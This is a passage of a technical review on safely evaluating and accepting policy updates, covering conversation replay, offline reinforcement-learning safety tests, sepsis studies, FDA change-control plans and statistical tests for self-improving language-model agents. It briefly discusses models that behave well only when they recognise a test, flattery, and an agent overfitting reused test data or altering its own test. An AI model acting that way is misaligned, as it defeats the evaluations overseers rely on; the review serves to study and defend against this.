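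Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that models can't easily recognise the replays as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of those from traditional evaluations. Replaying would therefore be less likely to give a misleadingly good result for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

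Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of the method with public data. In a companion post, OpenAI describes replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with five of its models. The average error for the GPT-5 models was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. People use chatbots differently now than when volunteers contributed to WildChat in 2023 and 2024, so some loss of accuracy was likely.

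Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because an untested agent can't safely act on live systems. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses for 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. Access to the original session, the code and past tool responses made the imitation so realistic that a model comparing real and simulated sessions could do no better than guess which was which.

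The simulation stops after one answer, so it can't show how users respond to the new model or how their habits change. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary. In a case like GPT-4o, a replay that measured flattery could probably have shown that the new model flattered people more than the old one, but not how months of flattery would affect them.

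## The loop for offline agents, and how it performed (2021 to 2024)

Daedalus, the repeated algorithm from 2015, collected its data by running policies it had already accepted, so the probability of every logged action was known. It also searched for candidates close to the initial policy. But a developer who learns from a human trader or from hospital records can't tell the trader what to try, doesn't know how likely the trader was to choose each action, and may end up with a policy that acts very differently from anyone in the records.

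Radi and colleagues adapted the loop to these conditions and presented it on December 14, 2021, at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. At the time, researchers mostly measured the progress of offline agents by running them in a simulator, which is no help to a developer who has only a log. Studies of off-policy evaluation had mainly used fixed candidates, often related to the behaviour policy. Radi and colleagues wanted to know whether a lower bound could show when a policy that was still learning had become good enough to take over. The fullest account of the experiments is a master's thesis, *A Framework for Safe Evaluation of Offline Learning* (Radi, 2022). Radi Abdelwahed and colleagues published a revised version in 2024. (Radi and Radi Abdelwahed are the same person.)

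### The algorithm

The developer chooses a risk level δ, the number of trajectories per round, a training method and an off-policy estimator. The 2024 version then repeats six steps:

1. Request new trajectories from the existing controller.
2. Split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Add the training part to the pool from earlier rounds.
4. Train the policy on the whole pool.
5. Compute a lower bound on the policy's performance from this round's test part.
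6. If the bound is above the existing controller's estimated performance, return the policy and its bound. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Unlike Daedalus, the algorithm stops at the first pass. It may also never stop, so the researchers limited their experiments to ten rounds.

For step 5 they used the bootstrap with 2,000 resamples, taking the 100th lowest estimate as the bound when δ = 0.05. They chose the bootstrap because exact bounds are often too loose on small data sets, and they accept that it is only semi-safe. They cite a 2007 study that used genes to predict heart disease as evidence that the bootstrap is safe enough for medicine. But that study involved an ordinary prediction problem without importance weights, so it is weak evidence of how well the bootstrap works here.

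Each round tests on new data to avoid the winner's curse, and the test part is much larger than the training part, as in the 2015 algorithm.

The algorithm never returns used test trajectories to the training pool. Returning them would be harmless, because the next test uses new ones. In the first experiment, it would have increased the pool in round 4 from 80 trajectories to 920.

### Mountain car

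In the first experiment, the car lost one point for every step it took to reach the hilltop. The researchers imitated a mediocre controller with a partly trained agent that acted at random 30% of the time. Each round supplied 300 trajectories, 20 for training and 280 for testing. They ran the experiment 40 times and measured each policy's true performance over 1,000 runs in the simulator.

They compared three training methods. Behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions. Double DQN estimates the value of every action and selects the one with the highest estimate, even if it is rare in the log. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) also estimates values, but excludes actions that the behaviour policy seldom takes.

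Behaviour cloning could only match the old controller, while the other two methods produced better policies. Not every estimator detected the improvement. For Double DQN, the lower bound rose above the baseline in round 4 with two estimators: the model-based estimator, which simulates the policy in a learned model, and the weighted doubly robust estimator, which corrects a model's predictions with importance weights. With weighted importance sampling, the bound stayed below the baseline in all ten rounds, so a developer relying on it would have kept collecting data from the old controller despite already having a better policy.

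The average gap between the lower bound and the true performance, in points, was:

| Estimator | Behaviour cloning | BCQ | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 28.7 | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| Model-based | 22.7 | 13.6 | 7.9 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.6 | 12.8 | 6.2 |

Returns in this experiment ranged from about −100 to −10, so a gap of 49 points makes a bound nearly useless. Importance sampling did best with behaviour cloning, whose policy stays close to the logged behaviour, and worst with Double DQN, which doesn't have that restriction. When a few trajectories have most of the importance weight, some resamples consist mainly of bad trajectories, and those resamples determine the lower bound.

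The other two estimators did best on the Double DQN policy, possibly because a good policy reaches the goal in fewer steps, which leaves less time for model errors to build up.

### Pendulum

The second experiment used a pendulum that the agent has to swing upright and keep there by applying a force of any strength. Each trajectory had 50 steps, and each round supplied 100 trajectories for training and 400 for testing. BEAR, a method that keeps the policy within the range of actions found in the data, took the place of Double DQN. The average gaps were:

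| Estimator | Behaviour cloning | BEAR | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 268.5 | 432.2 | 602.5 |
| Model-based | 33.5 | 19.0 | 25.0 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 161.1 | 54.8 | 307.1 |

Returns here ranged from about −1,200 to 0. BEAR and BCQ both improved on the old controller, and weighted importance sampling again failed to detect the improvement. The gap for importance sampling grew as a policy's actions differed more from those in the log, and BCQ's actions differed most. The doubly robust estimator also uses importance weights, which probably explains its large gap for BCQ.

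Radi Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the behaviour policy's probabilities when they can model the environment well. They recommend importance sampling for short trajectories and policies trained to stay close to the log.

The first part of this advice is based on two problems that are unusually easy to model. In mountain car, the model had to predict only the car's next position and speed, because these determine the reward and when the run ends. In the pendulum problem, it also had to predict the reward, but not when the run would end, because every run had the same length. Radi reports that the model-based estimator failed to give tight bounds on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing with more complicated dynamics.

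Radi also used the true environment to tune the number of training updates so that the policies would outperform the old controller. A real developer wouldn't have this help. The experiments therefore show that some lower bounds can recognise a good policy, but not that a developer with only a log would have produced one.

### How often the bounds were too high

The researchers checked the risk level by counting how often the mountain-car bounds exceeded the policy's true performance, using 200 test trajectories. The error rates were generally at or below the allowed 5%. Weighted importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator each went slightly over in one case, which they expected more data to fix.

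Forty runs are too few to confirm that a bound's error rate is at most 5%. Even if the bound is never too high in 40 runs, its true error rate could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. If it is too high in two of the 40 runs, an observed rate of exactly 5%, the true rate could be as high as about 15%.

These errors also differ from false passes, which require a policy worse than the baseline. The experiments left little opportunity for false passes because the reported methods matched or improved on the old controller.

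For the pendulum problem, the researchers also trained a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous actions, but left it out of the results because it never beat the old controller. Running the safety test on this policy in every round would have shown whether the test serves its main purpose of rejecting bad policies.

### One round or the whole run

The 2021 paper's goal is to keep the probability of performing below the baseline to "at most δ", while Radi Abdelwahed and colleagues say "approximately δ" in 2024. The change reflects the fact that the bootstrap is inexact. Even an exact bound would not solve the problem that the risk level applies to each round separately, as it does with Daedalus.

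The researchers acknowledge this and recommend considering the guarantee only for the last round. But nobody chooses that round in advance. The loop stops when a policy passes, so any false pass occurs in the last round. Over ten rounds, the chance that the loop ends with a bad policy can be well above 5%.

Radi suggests running the full test only after an ordinary estimate shows an improvement. This saves computing time, but it doesn't reduce false passes if the estimate comes from the same test data. When the lower bound is above the baseline, the estimate almost always is too, so the skipped tests are almost always ones the policy would have failed. An estimate from the training data could rule out some false passes, but it would also delay some good policies.

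### Estimates inside the test

As in 2015, the baseline is an estimate. Here it is the average return in the log. If returns have a standard deviation of 30, the average of 300 trajectories has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a policy slightly worse than the old controller could pass the test.

The researchers also had to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities, by training a network to predict the logged actions. Estimated probabilities can give a more accurate result than the true ones. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses A or B by a fair coin toss, and a log of 100 decisions happens to contain 60 As. The candidate policy always chooses A, which always earns a reward of 1. With the true probability of 0.5, ordinary importance sampling estimates the candidate's average reward as 60 × (1 / 0.5) / 100 = 1.2, which is too high. With the observed frequency of 0.6, it gives the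 correct answer, 60 × (1 / 0.6) / 100 = 1.

Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, showed that for ordinary importance sampling, estimating the behaviour policy's probabilities reduces the variance in large samples, and using more of the trajectory's history reduces it further. But this also adds bias, which can be considerable in small samples. Their proof assumes that the fitted model can represent the true behaviour policy.

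Random actions in the log help an agent learn to outperform the old controller, but Radi found that they also make the behaviour policy harder to estimate.

The bootstrap captures only part of this uncertainty because the algorithm estimates the behaviour policy once and reuses that estimate for every resample. The doubly robust version also reuses a single value model and draws only 224 resamples to save time.

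### The sepsis study

The researchers then applied the method to the records of 19,418 intensive-care patients with sepsis. At each step, the agent chose among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The reward was 1 if the patient survived and −1 if the patient died. Just over 9% of the patients died, so the doctors' average return was about 0.82.

They used 70% of the records to train a BCQ policy and 30% to test it. They expected importance sampling to work fairly well, because trajectories had at most 19 steps and BCQ avoids treatments that doctors rarely chose. They expected the model-based estimator to perform poorly with 38 measurements per patient. In the 2024 version, they tested the policy 20 times during training and averaged the results over ten runs.

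The three estimators gave different answers:

- With weighted importance sampling, the estimate ended slightly above the doctors' performance, but the lower bound stayed below it.
- The model-based estimator showed no improvement during training. The researchers blame the difficulty of predicting patients' next measurements and whether they would die.
- With the doubly robust estimator, both the estimate and the lower bound eventually rose above the doctors' performance. (The article's text compares them with the policy's own lower bound, apparently a misprint.)

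A developer would therefore have deployed the policy if they used the doubly robust estimator but not if they used either of the others, and nobody could run the policy on patients to check which decision was right.

The thesis describes a longer version of the experiment, with 30 tests, and its conclusions are more cautious. The policy's doubly robust lower bound rose to about the doctors' level and then fell. Some doubly robust estimates were outside the possible range of −1 to 1, so Radi clipped them, but clipping doesn't make them accurate. For example, an estimate of 1.3 becomes 1, which would mean that every patient survives, and it still passes against a baseline of 0.82.

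The 2024 article nevertheless suggests that the doubly robust estimator can do better than importance sampling on this problem. That is plausible, since the estimator combines two sources of information, but the sepsis results can't support the claim because the true value isn't known. Radi notes that the estimators also have settings, such as the size of their networks, that need tuning. A developer can check these settings against the truth in a simulator, but not with hospital records.

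### Reusing the sepsis test set

The sepsis study also broke the rule about fresh test data because, according to a footnote, its test set was too small to divide among the rounds. Splitting the roughly 5,800 patients into 20 sets would have left about 290 in each, roughly as many as in the mountain-car tests. However, only about 26 patients in each set would have died, and the importance weights would have reduced the usable information further.

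A simpler remedy would have been to divide δ by 20, the number of versions of the policy. This would have been valid as long as nobody used the test results to adjust the training, because the versions came from the training records alone. The bound would then have been the 5th lowest of the 2,000 resamples instead of the 100th lowest. This is stricter, but it relies more on the bootstrap being accurate for extreme values.

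*SNPL* (2025) allows learning and testing on the same data. It adds random noise to the candidates' lower bounds before discarding the weaker ones, so no single record has much influence on which ones are kept. It then computes more cautious bounds for the remaining candidates and returns the existing policy if none passes. Its guarantee is approximate and improves as the data set grows.

### The same disagreement in other hospital studies

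*Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* evaluates a learned policy for dosing a sedative in intensive care. It uses weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network to predict the policy's return. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Records | Estimator | Learned policy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test set | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.39 (0.36 to 0.42) | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.03) |
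| Internal test set | Importance sampling | −0.48 (−3.20 to 1.22) | 0.28 (0.25 to 0.31) |
| Outside patients | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) | −0.44 (−0.47 to −0.40) |
| Outside patients | Importance sampling | 0.92 (0.01 to 2.67) | −0.25 (−0.36 to −0.14) |

The policy passes under fitted Q-evaluation on both sets of patients, but under importance sampling it passes only on the outside patients. The importance-sampling results rest on very little evidence, because the effective sample size was 3.3 of 2,531 admissions in the internal set and 8 of 274 in the outside set.

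The doctors' column provides a check on fitted Q-evaluation. When importance sampling evaluates the doctors' own policy, the weights should all be close to 1, so its estimate of 0.28 should be close to the average return in the records. Fitted Q-evaluation gives −0.05 for the same policy. Unless the two methods measured returns differently, fitted Q-evaluation was off by about 0.33 on the one policy whose performance is known, and the advantage it estimated for the learned policy was only 0.44. Any developer can run this check before trusting an estimator with a new policy.

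Some studies report a pass based on a single estimator. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, fitted Q-evaluation gives the learned policy a value of 1.94 (interval 1.91 to 1.96) and the doctors 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87). The intervals don't overlap, and the result is similar in a second database. But fitted Q-evaluation also gave narrow intervals in the dexmedetomidine study, where the other estimator gave a conflicting result.

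The problem remained in 2026. Pei and colleagues included a random policy in their sepsis comparison. The doubly robust method estimated its value as negative, and fitted Q-evaluation estimated it as positive. *EHR-MPC* (2026) evaluates sepsis policies with importance sampling and in a "digital twin", a learned simulator of patients, and acknowledges the familiar weaknesses of both methods.

### Later versions of the safety test

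Recent guides have kept the basic procedure but added checks before and after it. Steier recommends measuring coverage first and not attempting an improvement if coverage is poor. The developer then trains a policy, computes a confidence interval for its performance, and deploys it only if the interval is narrow and lies above the existing policy's estimated performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to limit what a newly deployed agent can do or put a safety layer around it, whereas the 2021 loop hands control to the agent once it passes the test.

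The test is easier to apply when software made the logged decisions. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) uses it for a policy that manages a coding agent's memory of earlier work. The log contains the probability of each choice, so nobody has to estimate it, and the test scores single decisions, so it doesn't multiply weights across a sequence. A candidate policy needs a good enough 95% lower bound before a limited live trial, and the test also accounts for how well the log covers the candidate's choices.

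*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) deals with actions that are missing from the log, such as recommending a new product. It uses the capped lower bound from 2015 during training and makes the new policy imitate the old one where the logged action looked promising.

A developer can't tell from any of this how long a loop that keeps failing is worth continuing. Radi proposed predicting how much data a policy would need before it could take over, but left this to future work. For their test of training data, Haroon and Fleming derived a formula for the chance of getting a certificate, based on how safe the highest-scoring trajectories are. The 200 labelled trajectories used for the test are enough to estimate that chance. A comparable formula for a policy would also have to predict how much the policy will improve with more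 training and how far its actions will move from those in the log.

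## Keeping the risk bounded over many updates

In the loops described so far, δ limits the risk of a single test, so the chance of at least one false pass grows with every round. Over ten independent tests of unsafe candidates at δ = 0.05, that chance can reach about 40%. It can be higher if the tests depend on each other, but as long as each test is valid, it can't exceed 50%, the sum of the ten risks.

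### Spending a total budget

A developer can instead fix a total risk for the whole run and divide it among the tests. Equal shares work for a planned number of tests, but a loop with no planned end needs shares that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give one such schedule, in which test number k runs at

δₖ = 6δ / (π²k²).

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to δ however long the loop runs.

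Smaller shares need more data. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality depends on ln(1/δₖ)/n, so keeping the same margin takes a number of records proportional to ln(1/δₖ). For a total risk of 0.05, this gives:

| Test number | Risk level | Records needed, compared with a test at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 4.2 times |
| 1,000 | 0.00000003 | 5.8 times |

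The logarithm keeps this practical for a developer who has a steady supply of new records. Failed tests also use up their shares. Wu and colleagues require the program to reserve each share before it reads any results, and a restart must not reset the count.

### Why old test data breaks the budget

The shares add up to a valid bound on the total risk only if the risk of each test stays within its assigned level given everything that happened earlier, including any test results that influenced the new candidate. Testing on fresh records ensures this, but if a test reuses old records, even a tiny δₖ may offer no protection.

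Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin tosses, so no program can truly do better than 50%. A developer submits 100 programs that guess at random and learns their scores, which differ from 50% by about 1.3 points on average, by luck. The developer then builds program 101, which takes a majority vote of the others after reversing the answers of those that scored below 50%. It gets about 60% of the test questions right. Its share of a 5% budget is 3 in a million, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 8 points and a lower bound of around 52%. The program will therefore usually pass against a baseline of 51%, although it would get only 50% of new questions right.

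The developer could do this because the test revealed exact scores. Daedalus2, the 2015 algorithm that reuses its test data, reveals little more than a pass or a fail in each round, so its inventors expected the damage to be small.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, restricts the feedback on purpose. A program compares each candidate's score on the training data with its score on the test set. If the two are within a threshold, say 6 points, it reports only the training score. If they are further apart, it reports the test score with some random noise added, and deducts this answer from a fixed allowance. (It also adds noise to the threshold.)

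With 1,000 training questions of the same kind, each random guesser's training and test scores would nearly always be within 6 points, so the developer would see only training scores. The majority vote would be tuned to luck in the training questions. It would score about 60% on those and 50% on the test set, and the program would report a figure close to 50%. The developer can run a great many checks against the test set this way, provided few of them reveal overfitting. Once the allowance for those few runs out, the developer needs new data.

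### Small losses that add up

Many tests tolerate a small loss, since proving a strict improvement takes a lot of data and a new version may have other advantages. Suppose each test allows a loss of up to 2 points and makes no errors. If the tests compare each update with the latest version, ten updates can lose 20 points in total. Comparing each update with the original version instead keeps the total loss within 2 points.

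Drug researchers call the first pattern bio-creep. A drug that is slightly worse than the standard treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, and this repeats over later trials. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in software that detects disease. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was at most 5 points worse on each measure and better on at least one.

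In one simulation, the manufacturer kept submitting versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, swapping the two measures each time. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both by 1.25 points. In another, the submitted versions improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Sensitivity at the end, averaged over 50 runs, was:

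| Each new version must be acceptable compared with | Steadily worsening versions | Rising and falling versions |
|---|---|---|
| the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| every approved version, with a risk budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| (no updates) | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing each new version with the latest one allowed about nine harmful updates in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original prevented this, but much of the earlier gain was lost in the second simulation, because a version could perform much worse than the current one and still beat the original. The 2015 loop has the same weakness when its baseline stays fixed.

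The third rule avoids both problems. It compares a new version with the oldest approved version first, then with each later one, and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the test's full risk level, because an error can happen only if the new version passes the first comparison it should have failed.

Feng and colleagues set the budget at 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 steps. When a test drops out of the window, its share of the risk returns to the budget. Otherwise the budget would only shrink, and the rule would eventually approve almost nothing, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. However, the limit applies to each window, not to the software's whole life, so over 200 steps it permits roughly two and a half bad approvals.

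Caution also delays good updates. When each submitted version was 4 points better than the current one, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% with the third rule, 77.1% when comparing only with the latest version and 79.0% when approving everything. Feng and colleagues note that their risk-limiting rules can't control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing average performance. They suggest that one option is a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. The rules' guarantees also assume a stable patient population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this limit.

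### Change control plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration long approved only "locked" algorithms, and manufacturers had to submit later changes for separate review. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

The current rules are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the document also explains which changes still need a new submission.

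In the December 2024 version, which this one replaced, the FDA recommended that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes and set acceptance criteria for them in advance. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The agency was willing to consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically. A manufacturer that departs from its plan, for example by releasing an update that fails the criteria, would probably need a new submission.

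The law includes some protection against bio-creep. A manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. Small losses from later updates therefore can't lower the standard for the next product. An updated version can become the standard only after the FDA clears it in a new submission.

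Within a plan, protection depends on the acceptance criteria. If they only require an update to be nearly as good as the latest version, losses can build up between reviews, as in the simulations. Feng and colleagues studied software that informs doctors, not software that prescribes treatment, such as the vasopressin rule. They also point out that methods for reusing a stored test set can't evaluate a version that relies on measurements missing from that set.

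### Limiting the chance of any bad update

Some agents built on language models now propose changes to their own prompts, memory, tools and code. An early theoretical model for such agents is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites itself only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn, so Wu and colleagues replaced the proof with a statistical test. Their Statistical Gödel Machine works as follows:

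1. The agent proposes changes and tries them out on development data.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version and the scoring rule.
3. A separate program reserves a share of the risk budget.
4. Both versions attempt the same newly drawn tasks. The candidate replaces the current version only if the test shows an improvement.
5. The program records the attempt, and the agent continues from whichever version is now in place.

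The probability that the agent ever accepts a change that is not an improvement is then at most δ. If the scoring rule and the mix of tasks stay the same, the probability that performance never falls is at least 1 − δ. Because the test tolerates no loss, there is no bio-creep. Wu and colleagues credit Feng and colleagues as a main forerunner and also cite the 2015 work on policy improvement.

The agent must not be able to alter the test, the confirmation data or the record of how much of the allowed risk has been used. The guarantee holds even if the agent rewrites everything else. New data can be drawn at random from a fixed pool of tasks, even if some tasks repeat, but the result then applies only to that pool. An agent that had memorised the pool would really perform better on it but could still be worse on other tasks.

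Wu and colleagues used a program that changes its own settings for numerical integration to show why a strict test is needed. They ran it 2,000 times, for 40 rounds each, accepting any change that did better on eight sample tasks. In 76.5% of the runs, the program accepted at least one change that was not an improvement.

A strict test needs many tasks, though. If the true improvement is μ, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1, a Hoeffding test detects it with probability at least 1 − β when the number of tasks exceeds

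(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/δₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

At a risk level of 0.05, 1,800 tasks are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a 10-point improvement. At the risk level of the tenth test, about 3,400 are enough. Both numbers are 25 times larger for a 2-point improvement. Other tests can need fewer tasks.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) built a version of this test into a larger system for coding agents, but left it out of the live coding experiments because it took too long. Sengupta also considers it an open question whether the usual guarantees hold when an agent produces its own data and evaluator.

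### Limiting the share of bad updates

A user may be willing to accept a few bad updates if most are good. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, November 2026) presents TRUST, a method that limits the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. An ordinary safety test doesn't control this share, which was 47% in the earlier example with 1,000 candidates. TRUST counts an update as bad if its true score is at least ε below that of the version it replaces. A run that accepts nothing has a share of zero.

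The test uses an **e-value**, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the update is bad. A bad update therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching an e-value of 20, since otherwise the average would be above 1. Here the e-value is the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that the update isn't bad, much as in the confidence sequences described earlier.

Both versions attempt the same task, and D is the new version's score minus the current one's. TRUST converts D, which lies between −1 and 1, to Y = (1 + D)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. For a bad update, Y averages at most u = (1 − ε)/2. After each task, the gambler's money is multiplied by

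1 + η × (Y − u)/u,

where η is the fraction of the money at stake, chosen before the result is known. With ε = 0.10, u is 0.45. If the gambler stakes half the money each time, it grows by 61% when only the new version solves the task, grows by 6% when the versions tie, and halves when only the current version solves it. TRUST accepts the update as soon as the money reaches 1/α, where α is the risk level for that round.

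The budget rule makes α grow with success. In the experiments, the limit on the share was 0.30 and there were 30 rounds, so the default charge was 0.01 per round. The risk level is

α = charge × (number of updates accepted so far + 1).

For the first update to be accepted, its test must turn 1 dollar into 100. After four acceptances, α is 0.05, so 20 dollars are enough. By comparison, the tenth test of a Statistical Gödel Machine with a total risk of 0.05 would require about 3,300 dollars.

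TRUST can do this because each bad update makes up a smaller share of the total as more updates are accepted. A bad update accepted after four others makes up at most a fifth of the accepted updates. Its probability of acceptance is at most 0.05, so it adds at most 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.01 to the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, which is exactly the amount TRUST counts for that round. These amounts add up to at most 0.30 over all rounds.

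A language model can shift the budget toward updates that look promising. It does so before the test, so a poor judgment wastes some of the budget but doesn't weaken the guarantee. In an ablation on one benchmark, the final score was 44.9% with this guidance and 43.8% without it, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

### What TRUST assumes about reused data

TRUST tests every update on tasks from the same pool of 200 and returns them to the pool afterwards. To compensate, it raises u by up to β = 0.01, depending on how likely the next task is to be a reused one. (This β is unrelated to the one in the formula for the number of tasks.) The guarantee then depends on the assumption that, on reused tasks, a bad update's average Y is at most β above the normal limit. In the original scores, this means reuse can make a bad update look at most 2 points better than the limit.

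Gao and colleagues don't show how to find the right β from data, and an agent that exploited exact scores could easily exceed β. For example, with 200 coin-toss questions and 30 random guessers, the majority-vote trick would add about 12 percentage points to the test score. The agents in the study were not trying to cheat, but feedback from earlier rounds can include failed cases, which an agent could fit too closely.

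On one benchmark, the correction reduced the share of accepted updates that were not improvements from 23% at β = 0 to 10% at β = 0.01 and 0% at β = 0.03. However, a β that works on one benchmark may be too small for an agent that learns more from its feedback.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, suggest requiring each change to improve the validation score by a set margin and capping the capacity of the models the agent can reach, meaning how many different patterns those models could fit. Without a cap, an agent that fits curves might make them more complex whenever that improves its score, and could end up able to fit any pattern, including pure noise. With a cap that suits the amount of data, a single error bound covers every model the agent could reach. Wang and colleagues prove that standard learning guarantees still hold after self-modification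 only if this capacity stays bounded. A useful cap may be hard to set for an agent built on a large language model, which can already fit a huge variety of patterns.

### How the two approaches performed

Gao and colleagues compared several acceptance rules on two question-answering benchmarks and a programming benchmark, using two language models. They ran each combination five times for 30 rounds and judged the accepted updates on 300 separate examples. The averages over all six combinations were:

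| Acceptance rule | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Proposed improvements accepted | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.59% | 51% | 23.6 |
| PACE, a separate test in each round | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.8 |

TRUST reduced the share of accepted updates that were not improvements from 45.59% to 2.78% and had the highest average gain. Accepting any higher score gained almost as much overall, and more in two of the six combinations, but performance was less stable. Its largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5 points, compared with 0.05 points for TRUST.

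These results are weaker evidence for TRUST's budget rule than they seem. PACE had an even lower share of bad updates, although it doesn't limit errors across rounds. TRUST's advantage over PACE was that it accepted more improvements. Few updates passed, and the standard errors imply that all of TRUST's mistakes came from two of its 30 runs. With 300 examples, it is also hard to tell a small improvement from a small loss.

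The Statistical Gödel Machine did poorly because it had too little data for its much stronger guarantee. With 200 tasks and a total risk of 0.05, the new version must score 19 percentage points higher than the old one to pass the first Hoeffding test and 28 points higher to pass the tenth.

TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than its results. At the settings used, an average of 30% of accepted updates could lower performance by 10 points or more, and each of the others could lower it by almost 10. Because TRUST compares each update with the latest version, small losses can also accumulate, a problem called bio-creep. Ten updates that each lose 5 points would lower performance by 50 points without any of them counting as bad.

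An update that changes nothing could also pass in the first round after 86 ties, if the gambler stakes half the money each time. Accepting it would then make the next test easier. Feng and colleagues had warned that a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions, so their ratio counts only versions that proved strictly better than the last one counted.

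### An impossibility argument

Scrivens argued in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (March 2026) that tests of this kind can't support endless self-improvement. Scrivens requires the risks of accepting an unsafe update to have a finite sum over an endless run, and the chances of accepting a safe one to have an infinite sum. Otherwise, either errors keep accumulating or the agent eventually stops improving.

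Suppose a test gives each update a score and accepts those above a cutoff. If the scores of safe and unsafe updates overlap, a stricter cutoff also rejects more of the safe ones. When both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the largest possible number of acceptances among N safe updates is

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where B is the total risk and Δ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this.

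With a million updates and a total risk of 1, each update gets a risk of one in a million, so the cutoff must be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score. If Δ is 1, the cutoff is 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe score, and the test accepts only 87 of every million safe updates. With a total risk of 0.05, it would accept about 8. A formal verifier that proved half of the million safe updates safe would accept 500,000.

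Scrivens also proves that if the risk per update falls like 1/kᵖ with p above 1, as in the schedule of Wu and colleagues, the expected number of acceptances stays finite even over an endless run. The proof holds for a wide range of score distributions, as long as they overlap and stay the same over time.

The formula depends heavily on Δ:

| Separation Δ | Safe updates accepted out of a million |
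|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,950 |
| 3 | 39,800 |
| 4 | 226,000 |
| 5 | 597,000 |

In three control systems, Scrivens measured separations of 0.06 to 0.09, at which the formula allows fewer than two acceptances in a million. The tests in that framework use features of the changed parameters to evaluate an update. A held-out safety test instead averages results from running the new version or from records of what happened. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so the separation Δ grows with that square root. If 600 records give a separation of 1, 15,000 give a separation of 5.

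Larger tests can even need fewer records for each improvement they accept. A million tests with 600 records each use 600 million records to accept 87 safe updates, or about 7 million records per acceptance. With 15,000 records each, they use 15 billion records but accept 597,000 updates, or about 25,000 records per acceptance.

Tests that grow slowly can also meet both of Scrivens's conditions. For example, a developer might use the schedule δₖ = 6δ/(π²k²) with δ = 0.05 and want at least a 50% chance of accepting each 2-point improvement. By the formula of Wu and colleagues, 36,500 new tasks are enough for the first test and 206,000 for the millionth. The risks add up to at most 0.05, while the expected number of accepted improvements grows without limit if the agent keeps finding improvements of that size. This is consistent with Scrivens's theorem, which requires the separation to stay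 bounded and so rules out only tests with a limited amount of evidence per update.

A million such tests would still use about 190 billion new tasks. That may be possible for short tasks that a computer can generate and mark, but not for hospital records. If the improvements are half as large, the tests need four times as many tasks. If a kind of harm doesn't affect the score, the separation between safe and harmful updates is zero, however large the test is.

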